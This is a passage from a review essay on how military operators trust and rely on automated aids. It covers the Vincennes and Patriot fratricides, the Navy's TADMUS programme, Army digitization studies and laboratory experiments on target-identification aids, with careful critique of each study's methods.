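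The Navy probably did not invent the tape evidence to protect its expensive Aegis system, because the tapes also embarrassed the Pentagon. Crowe had first announced that the plane was diving, was flying at more than 500 miles an hour and was outside its normal corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times's *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty's findings contradicted him on all three points. There are still some grounds for suspicion, since the head of an Aegis program office led the technicians who analysed the tapes, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that senior officers had feared for the system's reputation.

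The case also does not fit the standard experiment on trust in automation well, because the false altitude reached Rogers through two other people. In the standard experiment, one participant accepts or refuses the advice of one machine. Researchers who gave Rogers a questionnaire about his trust in Aegis that morning would have learned little about why he fired.

### The Navy studies its own officers

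The Navy's main research response was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a programme sponsored by the Office of Naval Research. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, who worked on its training system, trace it to two opposite failures, the Vincennes shootdown and the attack on the frigate USS Stark. An Iraqi aircraft had hit Stark with missiles in 1987 without the ship defending itself, and the Navy afterwards stressed to its captains that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Simply making crews quicker or slower to fire would have prevented one disaster but made the other more likely, so crews had to become better at telling the two situations apart.

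Two Navy laboratories, in San Diego and Orlando, shared the work. They built a test-bed with six workstations that simulated those in the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, the room from which the crew fights the ship. Kowalski, a researcher from a German military centre for ships and naval weapons, reported early results from it. The programme planned to use Navy officers and enlisted personnel as subjects, and one early analysis covered ten team runs through its scenarios. The researchers recorded the types of error teams typically made so that the designers of a new display could address them.

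Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) described the resulting display in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. They had first tested people on existing equipment in tense peacekeeping scenarios close to shore, roughly the situation Vincennes had been in, and concluded that experienced decision makers "were not well served" by it. If experienced officers struggled with the standard displays in a simulator, the crew of Vincennes were probably not unusually careless.

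The designers based their work on theories of how officers reason. An experienced officer often recognises a situation as a familiar type and knows at once what to do, which psychologists call recognition-primed decision making. When the pattern is unclear, the officer compares explanations to find the one that best fits the evidence. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, presented the programme as an attempt to apply these theories and newer interface technology in a decision support system. The prototype's six modules combined raw data into a form an officer could use directly, with as little mental arithmetic as possible.

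With a display like this, an officer who sees the word "descending" no longer has to compare two numbers, but has to trust the software that compared them, which may create a new problem. The designers were, in effect, automating the analysis stage. The baseline tests are a good argument for this because they exposed the faults of the old displays, but they do not show whether officers would have noticed when the new modules were wrong.

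The other half of the programme was training. McCarthy and colleagues built a self-paced trainer that taught both facts and procedures for air warfare. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a plan for the last phase, which was to study training and decision support together and draw up guidelines for combining them. There is some evidence that this general kind of training works. In one experiment on tactical decision-making, training strategies significantly changed how well teams performed, although the amount of stress applied had no conclusive effect. The teams may have coped well with the stress, or the laboratory may have been much less stressful than combat.

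TADMUS is evidence against the claim that researchers ignored command and control. It ran for more than seven years, simulated a real command room and set out to test serving personnel. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that researchers neglected trust. Its researchers framed their subject as decision-making under stress, and asked how well people used information rather than how far they believed the machine that supplied it. They also published much of the work as grey literature.

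### Screens in the Army's vehicles

From the late 1990s the US Army put networked computers into its combat units, a programme it called digitization. Commanders and vehicle crews could see the same map, with icons for friendly and enemy units, and send each other plans and orders electronically. The Army hoped this would make units faster and reduce fratricide.

In two papers, John Barnett, a psychologist at the Army Research Institute and a former Air Force officer, asked whether soldiers would have the same trouble with automation as airline pilots. Barnett and Holmquist (2001), in *Human Sergeants, Robot Soldiers*, discussed Future Combat Systems, a planned family of vehicles and weapons that might include semi-autonomous robots. They had no system to test, so they argued by analogy from aviation.

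Cockpit automation often saves work at the wrong time. A flight computer reduces pilots' work while they are cruising and have little to do, but needs extensive reprogramming during the approach, when they are busiest. Automation can also shift responsibility down to the junior team members who operate the machines, and their leaders may then no longer know what is going on. The leaders on Vincennes had a similar difficulty, since junior petty officers read the transponder and the altitude.

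Barnett and Holmquist doubted that anyone could both monitor robots and direct several at once, because monitoring a machine takes sustained attention and directing several divides it. They suggested giving soldiers further automated aids to help manage the automation. This seems risky, because someone then has to monitor the aids.

They were less careful about trust. They wrote that operators typically trust a machine implicitly until it fails and then distrust it almost completely, although John Lee's experiments, which they cited, had found that trust partly recovered. They also hoped that soldiers would hardly be able to tell a virtual robot from a real one on their screens, so that simulation would predict behaviour in the field. That may be true for interface layout, but it is harder to believe for lethal decisions.

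For the follow-up, *Automation Integration*, Barnett and Meliza (2003) took a list of 114 problems and concerns about flight-deck automation, which civil aviation researchers had distilled from more than 2,400 citations. They looked for the same concerns in Army units that were already digitised, using field observations, interviews with soldiers, manuals and earlier research. They set aside ten items that only made sense in aircraft and one that they could not classify. Of the remaining 103, they found 64 (62 per cent) in the Army.

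Some of their examples are more informative than the percentage:

- Soldiers expect an icon for every friendly unit nearby, so they may take a unit without one for an enemy and fire on it.
- Crews often assume that a working screen means a working connection, when the network has dropped out and the picture is old.
- Vehicle leaders should keep their heads out of the hatch much of the time, but monitoring the screen draws their attention inside.
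- One unit that had grown used to receiving plans electronically lost its systems and then failed to use many of the older methods for getting orders out quickly.

The missing icon resembles the air-defence operator's false missile label, except that here the soldier draws a conclusion from what the screen does not show. In this way, a system intended to prevent fratricide can cause it. The unit that lost its systems is an example, from serving soldiers, of the fading skills that Bainbridge had described in process plants.

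The figure of 62 per cent needs more caution. Barnett and Meliza judged the matches themselves, and some items were so general ("training may be inadequate") that almost any new technology would match them. A match meant only that a concern existed in both places, not that it was equally serious. The proliferation of software versions, for example, was a major nuisance in Army units, but pilots had mentioned it only once in the aviation data. The study supports borrowing from aviation as a starting point, but because the researchers began with aviation's list, they would have missed any concern peculiar to the Army.

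For a study published in *Military Psychology* in 2007, 24 enlisted soldiers and 12 officers in the Army filled in a questionnaire before and after a classroom course on one digital system. They generally thought such systems were useful and worth the extra effort of learning them. The study asked the right people, but it measured their attitudes toward the systems rather than their reliance on them.

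### When people use a system they distrust

Mark Daly, an Air Force captain, tested reliance directly in his master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (2002). He asked what happens when people have reason to doubt a system but are too busy to do without it. An earlier thesis by Fields had raised the question by accident. Fields found that hints of an enemy attack on the computers did not affect how much participants trusted the information, and some participants explained that they had been too busy to verify it or had forgotten that they could.

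Daly used a training simulator for weapons directors, who sit aboard a radar aircraft and send fighters to intercept threats. Participants defended Malta against a fictional enemy. They could direct each aircraft by hand, which took at least three mouse clicks, or accept the software's recommendations, one at a time or all at once. Daly measured reliance as the share of recommendations they accepted, and measured trust with a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6.

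He divided 40 people into four equal groups. Two groups read a briefing which said that an enemy had attacked the system and that its recommendations were about 15 per cent less reliable. One warned group and one unwarned group then had to deal with about two and a half times as many aircraft. Trust was high, at about 5, in all four groups before the final scenario, and then it diverged between groups.

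| Briefing | Task load | Trust afterwards (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | Low | 4.72 | 82% |
| No warning | High | 4.90 | 84% |
| Warning | Low | 3.54 | 42% |
| Warning | High | 3.38 | 62% |

The warning lowered both trust and use. But among the participants who had read it, those with a heavier workload accepted 20 percentage points more of the advice, even though they did not trust it more. Without the warning, the heavier workload made a difference of only 2 points. Trust and use correlated fairly closely across all 40 participants (0.68), partly because the warning lowered both in the same two groups.

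Daly concluded that task load weakens the link between trust and use. His comparisons of pairs of groups support this, but the conclusion depends on the difference between the two effects, which is 18 points (20 minus 2). A direct test of that difference, calculated from his published figures, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*t* = 1.98, where 2.03 would be needed). With ten people in each group, the evidence is only suggestive.

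Daly's computers were not powerful enough to alter the recommendations during the scenario, so the software worked equally well for everyone. Participants never saw it begin to fail, and those who rejected its advice were responding to what they had read. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a warning. It does not show whether the busy group was wrong to rely more on the software, because the advice they accepted was no worse than before.

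Daly saw military uses for the result. A rumour of sabotage might slow an enemy's decisions by making operators distrust good equipment, while real sabotage might do most damage when operators were too busy to act on their doubts. To protect his own side, he suggested adding staff when operators were overloaded and showing the system's reliability on the screen.

Daly and two members of his thesis committee, David Biros and Gregg Gunsch, published a paper on this research in the journal *Group Decision and Negotiation* in 2004. It reported that people relied more on automation when their workload was higher, and later researchers have cited it for that general finding. However, the thesis participants were graduate students at the institute, ranked from second lieutenant to major, and undergraduates training to become officers. All wore uniforms to help create a military atmosphere, but none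 had worked as a weapons director. Daly thought this inexperience might have inflated their trust, and he wanted someone to repeat the experiment with actual weapons directors. Researchers at the University of South Florida had designed the original version of his questionnaire for them.

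## 2001 to 2012: Experiments on identification and targeting aids

Daly's participants decided whether to accept a computer's advice about where to send fighters. In the years around his thesis, other researchers studied the narrower decision of whether a figure or vehicle in view belonged to the enemy. Aids for this decision were the largest group in Hoff and Bashir's count of studies, so researchers paid close attention to military operators' equipment, even if they neglected the operators.

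### What silence means

*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) distinguishes blue-force tracking, which gives soldiers the positions of friendly units, from identify-friend-foe equipment, which checks one target at a time. David Bryant, who managed a Canadian defence research project on the subject, described an infantry version of identify-friend-foe equipment in *Combat Identification (15au)* (2009). A soldier aims a rifle fitted with a laser interrogator, and if the target is a friend, a transponder on the target's helmet decodes the laser signal and replies.

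A transponder reply is good evidence that the target is a friend. A missing reply is harder to interpret, because enemies and civilians have no transponder and a friend's may be broken. A missing icon on a digital map is similarly hard to interpret, and Barnett and Meliza feared that soldiers would take it as a sign of the enemy.

How much weight to give a lack of reply depends on who is in the area. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that 80 per cent of friends reply.

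| 100 targets | Friends who reply | Silent friends and civilians | Silent enemies | Chance that a silent target is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 friends, 50 enemies | 40 | 10 | 50 | 50 in 60 (83%) |
| 90 friends, 10 enemies | 72 | 18 | 10 | 10 in 28 (36%) |
| 40 friends, 30 enemies, 30 civilians | 32 | 38 | 30 | 30 in 68 (44%) |

The equipment is identical in all three rows. A soldier who treats silence as a sign of an enemy will usually be right in the first area and usually wrong in the other two.

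Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers and makes it easier to add other evidence. An enemy is always silent and a friend is silent 20 per cent of the time, so silence is five times as likely from an enemy. Where friends and enemies are equally common, silence moves the odds of an enemy from 1 to 1 to 5 to 1. Where friends outnumber enemies by nine to one, it moves them from 1 to 9 to 5 to 9. If the soldier then notices a weapon that enemies carry four times as often as friends do, the odds in the second area rise to 20 to 9, or 69 per cent. (This assumes that carrying the weapon has nothing to do with whether a friend's transponder works.)

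Whether to fire also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If killing a friend is ten times as bad as letting an enemy go, the soldier should fire only when the odds of an enemy are better than 10 to 1. Silence alone does not meet that threshold in either area. Other evidence must more than double the odds where friends and enemies are equally common, and raise them more than 18-fold where friends are nine times as common.

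Even if equipment is correctly labelled "80 per cent reliable", its user cannot work out from that figure alone how likely a silent target is to be an enemy, because the likelihood changes from place to place. The same problem applies to the air-defence operator's missile label.

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto who led some of the experiments described below, argued in an interview for Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that better identification tools are also in civilians' interest. This is true of a tool that recognises civilians, but the laser device can help them only indirectly, for instance by giving a soldier one less thing to work out. It could harm civilians if soldiers came to treat anyone who sent no reply as hostile.

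### Camouflaged soldiers at Fort Sill

Mary Dzindolet, Hall Beck, Linda Pierce and their colleagues ran some of the best-known experiments on this kind of aid. Pierce worked for the US Army Research Laboratory, which published the early results in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001).

Participants looked at about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, for about three-quarters of a second each. Roughly half showed a soldier in some degree of camouflage. After each photograph, a "contrast detector" displayed either a red circle with the word "present" or a green circle with the word "absent". The participants then gave their own answer at their own pace. They knew from early in the session whether their detector was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time.

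Participants made more errors when the detector was wrong (27 per cent) than when it was right (13 per cent), and this held at all three levels of accuracy. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people given the aid's answer first were more likely to misuse it than to disuse it. They attributed this to automation bias, in which participants used the aid's answer as a shortcut instead of studying the picture.

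That conclusion depends heavily on how the researchers defined the terms. They counted an error as misuse if the aid was also wrong and as disuse if the aid was right. By that definition, all the errors made by someone who sensibly obeys a very good aid count as misuse. The two averages came from a more complicated measure, but if they were ordinary error rates and applied to every group, people with the 90 per cent detector would have been wrong about 14 per cent of the time (a tenth of 27 plus nine-tenths of 13). Copying the detector's every answer would have made them wrong only 10 per cent of the time, so on these figures they relied on it too little. People with the 60 per cent detector would have been wrong about 19 per cent of the time, far less than the 40 per cent they would have got wrong by copying it. The result shows that the aid influenced people, but it is much weaker evidence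 that they trusted it too much.

In a related set of studies, participants gave their own answer before they saw the detector's. At the end, they had to choose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Some had already learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Even among those who knew the detector had done far better, 81 per cent chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67 per cent of college students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

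When asked to explain their choice, 23 per cent of the participants in one of the coupon studies wrote that they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves. John Lee had found the same comparison between trust and self-confidence in his simulated pasteurisation plant.

A student who was right 80 per cent of the time and turned down an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time would lose only 50 cents on average. Some people might accept that loss to be judged on their own work. We also can't tell how much the order of the answers mattered, because the two sets of studies also differed in what they measured. One measured how advice influenced the answer on each picture, and the other measured a single all-or-nothing choice at the end. Dzindolet and colleagues called the comparison "indirect evidence" of automation bias.

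### Why people gave up on a good aid

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reported three more studies with the same kind of photographs. At first, participants thought the aid was trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might make mistakes.

The explanation helped, but it also increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them. A person who learns that a contrast detector can mistake a shadow for a soldier has a reason to forgive the mistake, but she still does not know how often it will happen. Using explanations from software to fix trust is therefore risky, because an explanation that makes operators more comfortable with a bad aid makes their trust less well calibrated.

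Feedback about performance worked better. According to a summary in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015), disuse disappeared when participants received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own, even if they never saw its individual decisions. A plausible reason is that a running score includes the aid's correct decisions, which are easy to overlook, while a person watching individual decisions remembers the obvious mistakes.

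A battery or an infantry section could not easily use this remedy. The experimenters knew which photographs contained a soldier, so they could count right and wrong answers. In combat, people often do not learn for hours whether a target was hostile, and sometimes they never do. Exercises allow such a count, but only for targets that behave as the planners expected.

The participants in the 2003 studies were students at Cameron University in Lawton, Oklahoma, next to Fort Sill. The researchers had photographs of Fort Sill and support from an Army laboratory, but they tested students rather than the soldiers who trained there. This limits some of the findings more than others. Students and soldiers probably both notice errors more readily than successes. But the figure of 81 per cent reflects how good the students thought they were at spotting camouflage. Soldiers are trained to do this, so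 they might be more confident than students. That confidence might also be justified, in which case ignoring the aid would not be disuse.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

The Canadian project addressed calibration more directly. Bryant managed it from 2006 to 2009 at Defence R&D Canada, the government's military research agency. Jamieson's team at the University of Toronto, which included Lu Wang and Heather Neyedli, worked with the agency's Justin Hollands on trust in the laser interrogator and similar aids.

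The Toronto team first looked for a better way to measure reliance. Daly had used the share of recommendations that people accepted, which does not show whether they accepted too many or too few. The team instead used signal detection theory, which compares the share of enemies a participant correctly engages (the hit rate) with the share of friends the participant wrongly engages (the false-alarm rate). From these rates, researchers can calculate how well a person tells friends from enemies (sensitivity) and how ready that person is to fire (response bias).

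Suppose one soldier engages 84 per cent of enemies and 16 per cent of friends, while another engages 93 per cent of enemies and 31 per cent of friends. In the standard version of the theory, their sensitivity is the same:

*sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The difference is about 1 − (−1) = 2 for the more cautious soldier and about 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 for the other. The two soldiers see equally well, but the second is more willing to shoot.

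If researchers know the mix of targets and how serious each kind of mistake is, they can also calculate the best response bias. When nearly every silent target is an enemy, for example, a soldier should be more willing to fire on one. A soldier who is more willing to fire than the calculation warrants is relying on the aid too much, and one who is less willing is relying on it too little. This measures reliance better than counting accepted recommendations does, but it requires someone to decide how many missed enemies are as bad as killing one friendly soldier.

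Wang, Jamieson and Hollands then tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable the aid is. According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating its reliability themselves. Those who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but beliefs about its reliability were not closely related to reliance. When the experimenters told participants its true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate.

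Bryant took the pattern to mean that belief affects reliance through trust. The correlations fit that explanation. For example, if belief affected reliance only through trust, and both had a correlation of 0.6 with trust, their correlation with each other would be 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). But the correlations would fit other explanations too. People who happened to rely on the aid might afterwards have reported trusting it, to make sense of what they had done.

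The finding on disclosure is more useful because it suggests a simple remedy. But as the table of silent targets shows, the correct figure depends on how many friends and enemies are present. Experimenters can disclose it because they set those numbers in the simulation. An officer briefing a patrol would have to guess, and confidently giving a wrong figure could be worse than giving none.

A second experiment compared simulated aids that had features of real prototypes, such as the way a soldier activates the aid and the form of its answer. Differences in these features changed how much participants trusted the aid. Bryant warned that such a change in trust "may then influence" use, but participants' reliance on the aid generally did not change, which is another reason to doubt that trust questionnaires predict behaviour.

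A third experiment tested ways to show the aid's reliability on the screen. Participants became better at telling friends from enemies when a graphic faded and broke up as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability was shown together with the identification rather than separately. This last result is plausible, because the crew of the Vincennes also had to combine figures from separate displays under pressure.

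### Twenty-eight reservists and a cancelled field test

Bryant describes the people in these three experiments only as participants or subjects, and nothing in his account suggests that they were soldiers. He reports that a separate experiment in the same project tested 28 Canadian Forces reservists, who were part-time soldiers, but it studied their own judgement and not an aid.

Each reservist patrolled a virtual village in a modified version of the commercial game *Unreal Tournament* and completed four blocks of 12 encounters. In each encounter, the reservist decided whether a figure was a friend, a neutral or an enemy, and whether to engage. Before each block, they read a short description on the screen, which sometimes warned of a general threat.

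After a warning, the reservists were more likely to report an enemy. They did not identify real enemies significantly better, and they misidentified friends and neutrals slightly more often, although Bryant calls that effect marginal. The experiment compared, on a small scale, responses with and without a warning, a comparison missing from the explanation of the Vincennes shootdown as "scenario fulfillment". The result gives that explanation weak support. It also matters for identification aids, because a soldier who already expects an enemy will more easily take the lack of a reply as confirmation.

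Pak and colleagues acknowledge a few other studies from this period that tested people like the intended users, including one by Calhoun, Draper and Ruff in 2009. The Canadian researchers had also wanted to test their models of decision-making in a field exercise. They considered Bold Quest Plus, held at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2008, but they could not measure decisions directly there. The forward air controllers, whom Bryant counts among the key decision makers in combat identification, supplied no data because they were helping to run the exercise. The project spent 65,000 of the 100,000 dollars in its budget that year, because most of the money had been meant for a field test that did not take place.

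Bryant explained that exercises exist to train people, and their organisers are reluctant to change them so that scientists can compare conditions. He did not blame a lack of interest among researchers. He wrote that human factors had been "an afterthought" in the design of the Bold Quest exercises, which tested whether the tracking equipment worked. Researchers could hand out surveys, but he did not consider this an adequate study.

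He also noted that the project had left open whether soldiers who train with an identification aid will fail to learn to identify targets without it. Bainbridge had worried about experienced plant operators losing their skills, but a soldier who has always had the aid might never learn to identify targets alone. Experiments that last an hour or two cannot detect this.

### Confidence and the word "expert"

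An aid can also report its confidence in each answer. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested this with 41 people who searched for military targets in degraded images. They varied whether the aid was an "expert" or a "novice" and whether it reported confidence of 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

Participants were more willing to go along with the expert aid when it was highly confident, which would be good calibration if the aid's confidence matched its accuracy. But Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* reports that they were also more likely to confirm targets that the expert aid had falsely identified. Calling the aid an "expert" seems to have made people less critical of its mistakes.

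A displayed confidence percentage is useful only if someone has checked it against actual results. If an aid reports 75 per cent confidence on each of a hundred targets, about 75 of them should be real. If only 50 are, an operator who relies on the percentage will do worse than one who ignores it. The percentage can also become wrong without any change in the software, because an aid tuned where enemies are common will be overconfident where they are rare.

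This was doctoral research in a university laboratory, and neither account describes the participants as soldiers. Soldiers used to deferring to specialists might be more impressed by an "expert" label, while those who had often seen equipment disappoint might ignore it.

### Wrong information and wrong decisions

The identification aids in these experiments told people what a target was, while other military software tells them what to do about it. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), by Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman, compared the two. Parasuraman had helped devise the scheme that classifies automation by stage as well as by level.

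The 18 participants performed a "sensor to shooter" task, in which they used battlefield information to decide which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. They had four kinds of automated help. Information automation organised the facts about possible engagements but left the choice open. The other three were forms of decision automation, which ranked or recommended engagements. The researchers also varied how often the automation was right, and measured accuracy, speed, workload, trust and self-confidence.

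People decided faster with the automation than by hand when it was right. When the automation was more reliable overall, its wrong recommendations reduced people's accuracy more than its wrong information did, but both kinds of error reduced accuracy when it was less reliable.

A likely explanation is that someone given only organised facts still has to work out which engagement is best, and may notice that something is wrong, while someone given an answer can skip that step. They have more reason to do so if the answers are usually right, which agrees with what Lyell and Coiera reported about constantly accurate aids.

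Rovira and colleagues advised designers who could not guarantee fully reliable recommendations to provide information instead, or to let users inspect the raw data. This advice is sensible where a single wrong engagement would be a disaster, but their result does not show that information automation is better overall. In an invented example, both aids are right 80 per cent of the time. With recommendations, people choose correctly in 95 per cent of cases when the aid is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong. With information, the figures are 90 and 80 per cent. Overall accuracy is 88 per cent with either aid, because the small advantage of recommendations in the many cases where the aid is right offsets their larger disadvantage in the few where it is wrong. A designer choosing between them would therefore need to know how often the aid fails and how much harm each failure does.

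Some researchers have looked for a single level of reliability below which an aid is not worth having. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that earlier reviewers put this threshold at 70 per cent by averaging over widely varied studies, and that it needs further examination before it is applied to target identification. This caution is justified because an aid's usefulness also depends on how accurate the person is without it. An aid that is right 60 per cent of the time could help someone who would otherwise be guessing, but a person who is right more than 90 per cent of the time could do worse by deferring to an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time.

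Rovira and colleagues tested eighteen people in a laboratory simulation, a small sample for comparing several kinds of automation, and the participants were not serving targeting staff. The stage of automation may well affect trained staff's errors too, since the effect depends on whether people have to work through the facts for themselves. The size of the effect in trained staff is less certain, because an experienced targeting officer could recognise a bad recommendation at a glance, or could be so used to good ones that she no longer checks them.

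There is some evidence that experience does not remove the problem. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which a computer gave experienced pilots a poor plan for the route ahead. Many of them explored fewer alternatives than pilots who had received no plan.

Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot turned MIT researcher, saw the same risk in command and control, including missile strike planning. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), she argued that people tend to disregard contradictory information, or not look for it, once they accept a computer's solution as correct, and that time pressure can make this worse. For example, if a planner has a few minutes to match missiles to targets and the software proposes a complete set of pairings, she will probably check whether it looks reasonable but is unlikely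 to ask which pairings it left out.

Cummings thought that computers should do the repetitive work while people kept an active part in the decision. She advised against high levels of automation in command and control, where conditions change quickly and nobody can make the aid perfectly reliable. But time pressure is also the best argument for automating. When a crew has seconds to respond, as Patriot crews did when their system misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles in 2003, they may be unable to take an active part in the decision. Strike planners usually have more time, so her advice suits them better. Her paper was mainly an argument about design that drew heavily on aviation research, and its predictions about strike planners still needed testing.

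## 2003 to 2017: The Patriot fratricides and the Army's study of its operators

While researchers were testing students on simulated targeting aids, American Patriot crews in the 2003 Iraq war were deciding whether to fire missiles at objects that a computer had identified. They shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The US Army then had its own scientists study Patriot operators, at the request of a general who suspected that the operators trusted the automation too much.

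### Three incidents in eleven days

Patriot's main job in that war was to shoot down tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range missiles aimed at troops and bases. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. But a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

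The first incident happened over Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. A Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq, had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide what to do. They sent the object an electronic identification query, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

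The battery was operating autonomously, in the sense that it had no direct links to its battalion headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery.

Later in March, the crew of a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that they took for an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter and that the crew had attacked its radar in response. No aircrew died. The published accounts don't give the battery's operating mode or how long the F-16's crew had to decide.

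On 2 April 2003 a Patriot missile hit a Navy F/A-18C near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In his last email home, White had named American Patriots as one of his main worries, UPI (2003) reported. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that two batteries had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures. Its summary did not explain the misidentification or detail the broken procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The summary took more than 20 months to appear because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings, Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*. How long the crews had to decide and how much the computer did for them are not public.

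Patriot did well against real missiles. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board's task force counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Operators therefore had some reason to trust the system. But crews also engaged two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of these eleven targets was friendly.

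### How an aircraft became a missile

Hawley and colleagues, of the Army Research Laboratory, attributed the shootdowns to track misclassification, in which the computer mistakes one kind of tracked object for another. Patriot's computer classified each object by comparing its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types available around the world, and a Tornado descending to its base met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

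The crew did check the label by querying the track. They got no reply, which seemed to confirm that it was hostile. But the lack of a reply was also one of the criteria the computer used to classify a track as a missile, so the crew were largely counting the same evidence twice. Something similar could have happened with White's aircraft. If the crews of the two batteries compared their classifications, agreement would have reassured them, but two copies of the same software may well make the same mistake about the same aircraft.

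The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had other reasons to accept the label. The supposed missile was heading for them, so they could be killed if they waited. The Ministry of Defence said Patriot crews were trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their Army training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, with little on false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

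Trusting the label would have made more sense in the kind of war Patriot was designed for. The Defense Science Board's task force described the operating procedure as largely automatic, and thought this necessary under heavy missile attack, when most missile labels would be correct. In Iraq, coalition aircraft made more than 4,000 flights for every enemy ballistic missile. With some 60 batteries deployed, Patriot radars might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two shootdowns. No crew could have noticed an error rate that low from experience, and the software would have done very well on almost any test.

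### The Army studies its crews

Michael Vane, the general who asked for help, was then commander of Fort Bliss in Texas. He saw an "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot operators and a "lack of vigilance", in that they seemed not to take in what their displays showed. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes the laboratory's response, a project called Patriot Vigilance. Its staff spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot training and operations.

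In October 2004 they recommended that the Army redefine the operators' role so that operators actually oversaw the system, and that it reconsider how much expertise the job required. Three longer reports followed, on how automation changes the operator's job, on design and on training. All three are grey literature, but the first and third are publicly available.

Hawley and colleagues argue that automation had turned Patriot operators into supervisors, but the Army still trained them as operators. To explain the difference, they use Jens Rasmussen's scheme, which sorts behaviour into three kinds. Skill-based behaviour, such as entering a familiar command, needs no conscious control. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored instruction, such as to fire at a missile that meets certain criteria. Knowledge-based behaviour is working out what is happening and what to do when no rule fits. Operators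 need this third kind when a friendly aircraft has a broken transponder and is flying like a missile.

Automation takes over much of the skill-based and rule-based work and leaves people with situations that no rule covers. Yet an Army Board of Inquiry into the shootdowns criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" in place of "high-level judgment", and considered the weapon too deadly for crews with so little training. Hawley and colleagues thought the Army taught crews to fight an air battle in much the same way as it taught them to set up the equipment, which is a fixed sequence of steps. A trainee could pass a test on every step and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole.

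This criticism is stronger than saying that crews were inattentive. Vane had asked about vigilance, but even a fully alert crew who knew only the drill would still have fired at the Tornado, because the drill required it.

### One minute with a Tornado

Hawley and colleagues use the term "undisciplined automation" for automated systems whose developers did not properly consider how people would work with them. They describe the resulting problems in general terms, but the RAF inquiry contains enough detail to trace those problems through one engagement.

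The problems began before the Tornado appeared. The computer classified tracks, and the crew's task was to watch for ballistic missiles and step in if the computer was wrong. To do that, they had to know how the system should behave, and the displays had to help them see whether it was behaving correctly. The Defense Science Board's task force thought that Patriot's displays and software were poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. Even with better displays, the crew would still have been doing the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge had called impossible twenty years earlier.

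When the missile symbol came up, the crew lacked situation awareness. Hawley and colleagues use Mica Endsley's definition of the term: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next. The crew perceived the track. To understand it, they needed to know that coalition aircraft were returning to Ali Al Salem, but without full communications they had a poor picture of the airspace. To project its path, they needed to consider that an aircraft coming in to land would soon change course or level off, while a missile would keep coming. The computer's label made it easy to skip both understanding and projection.

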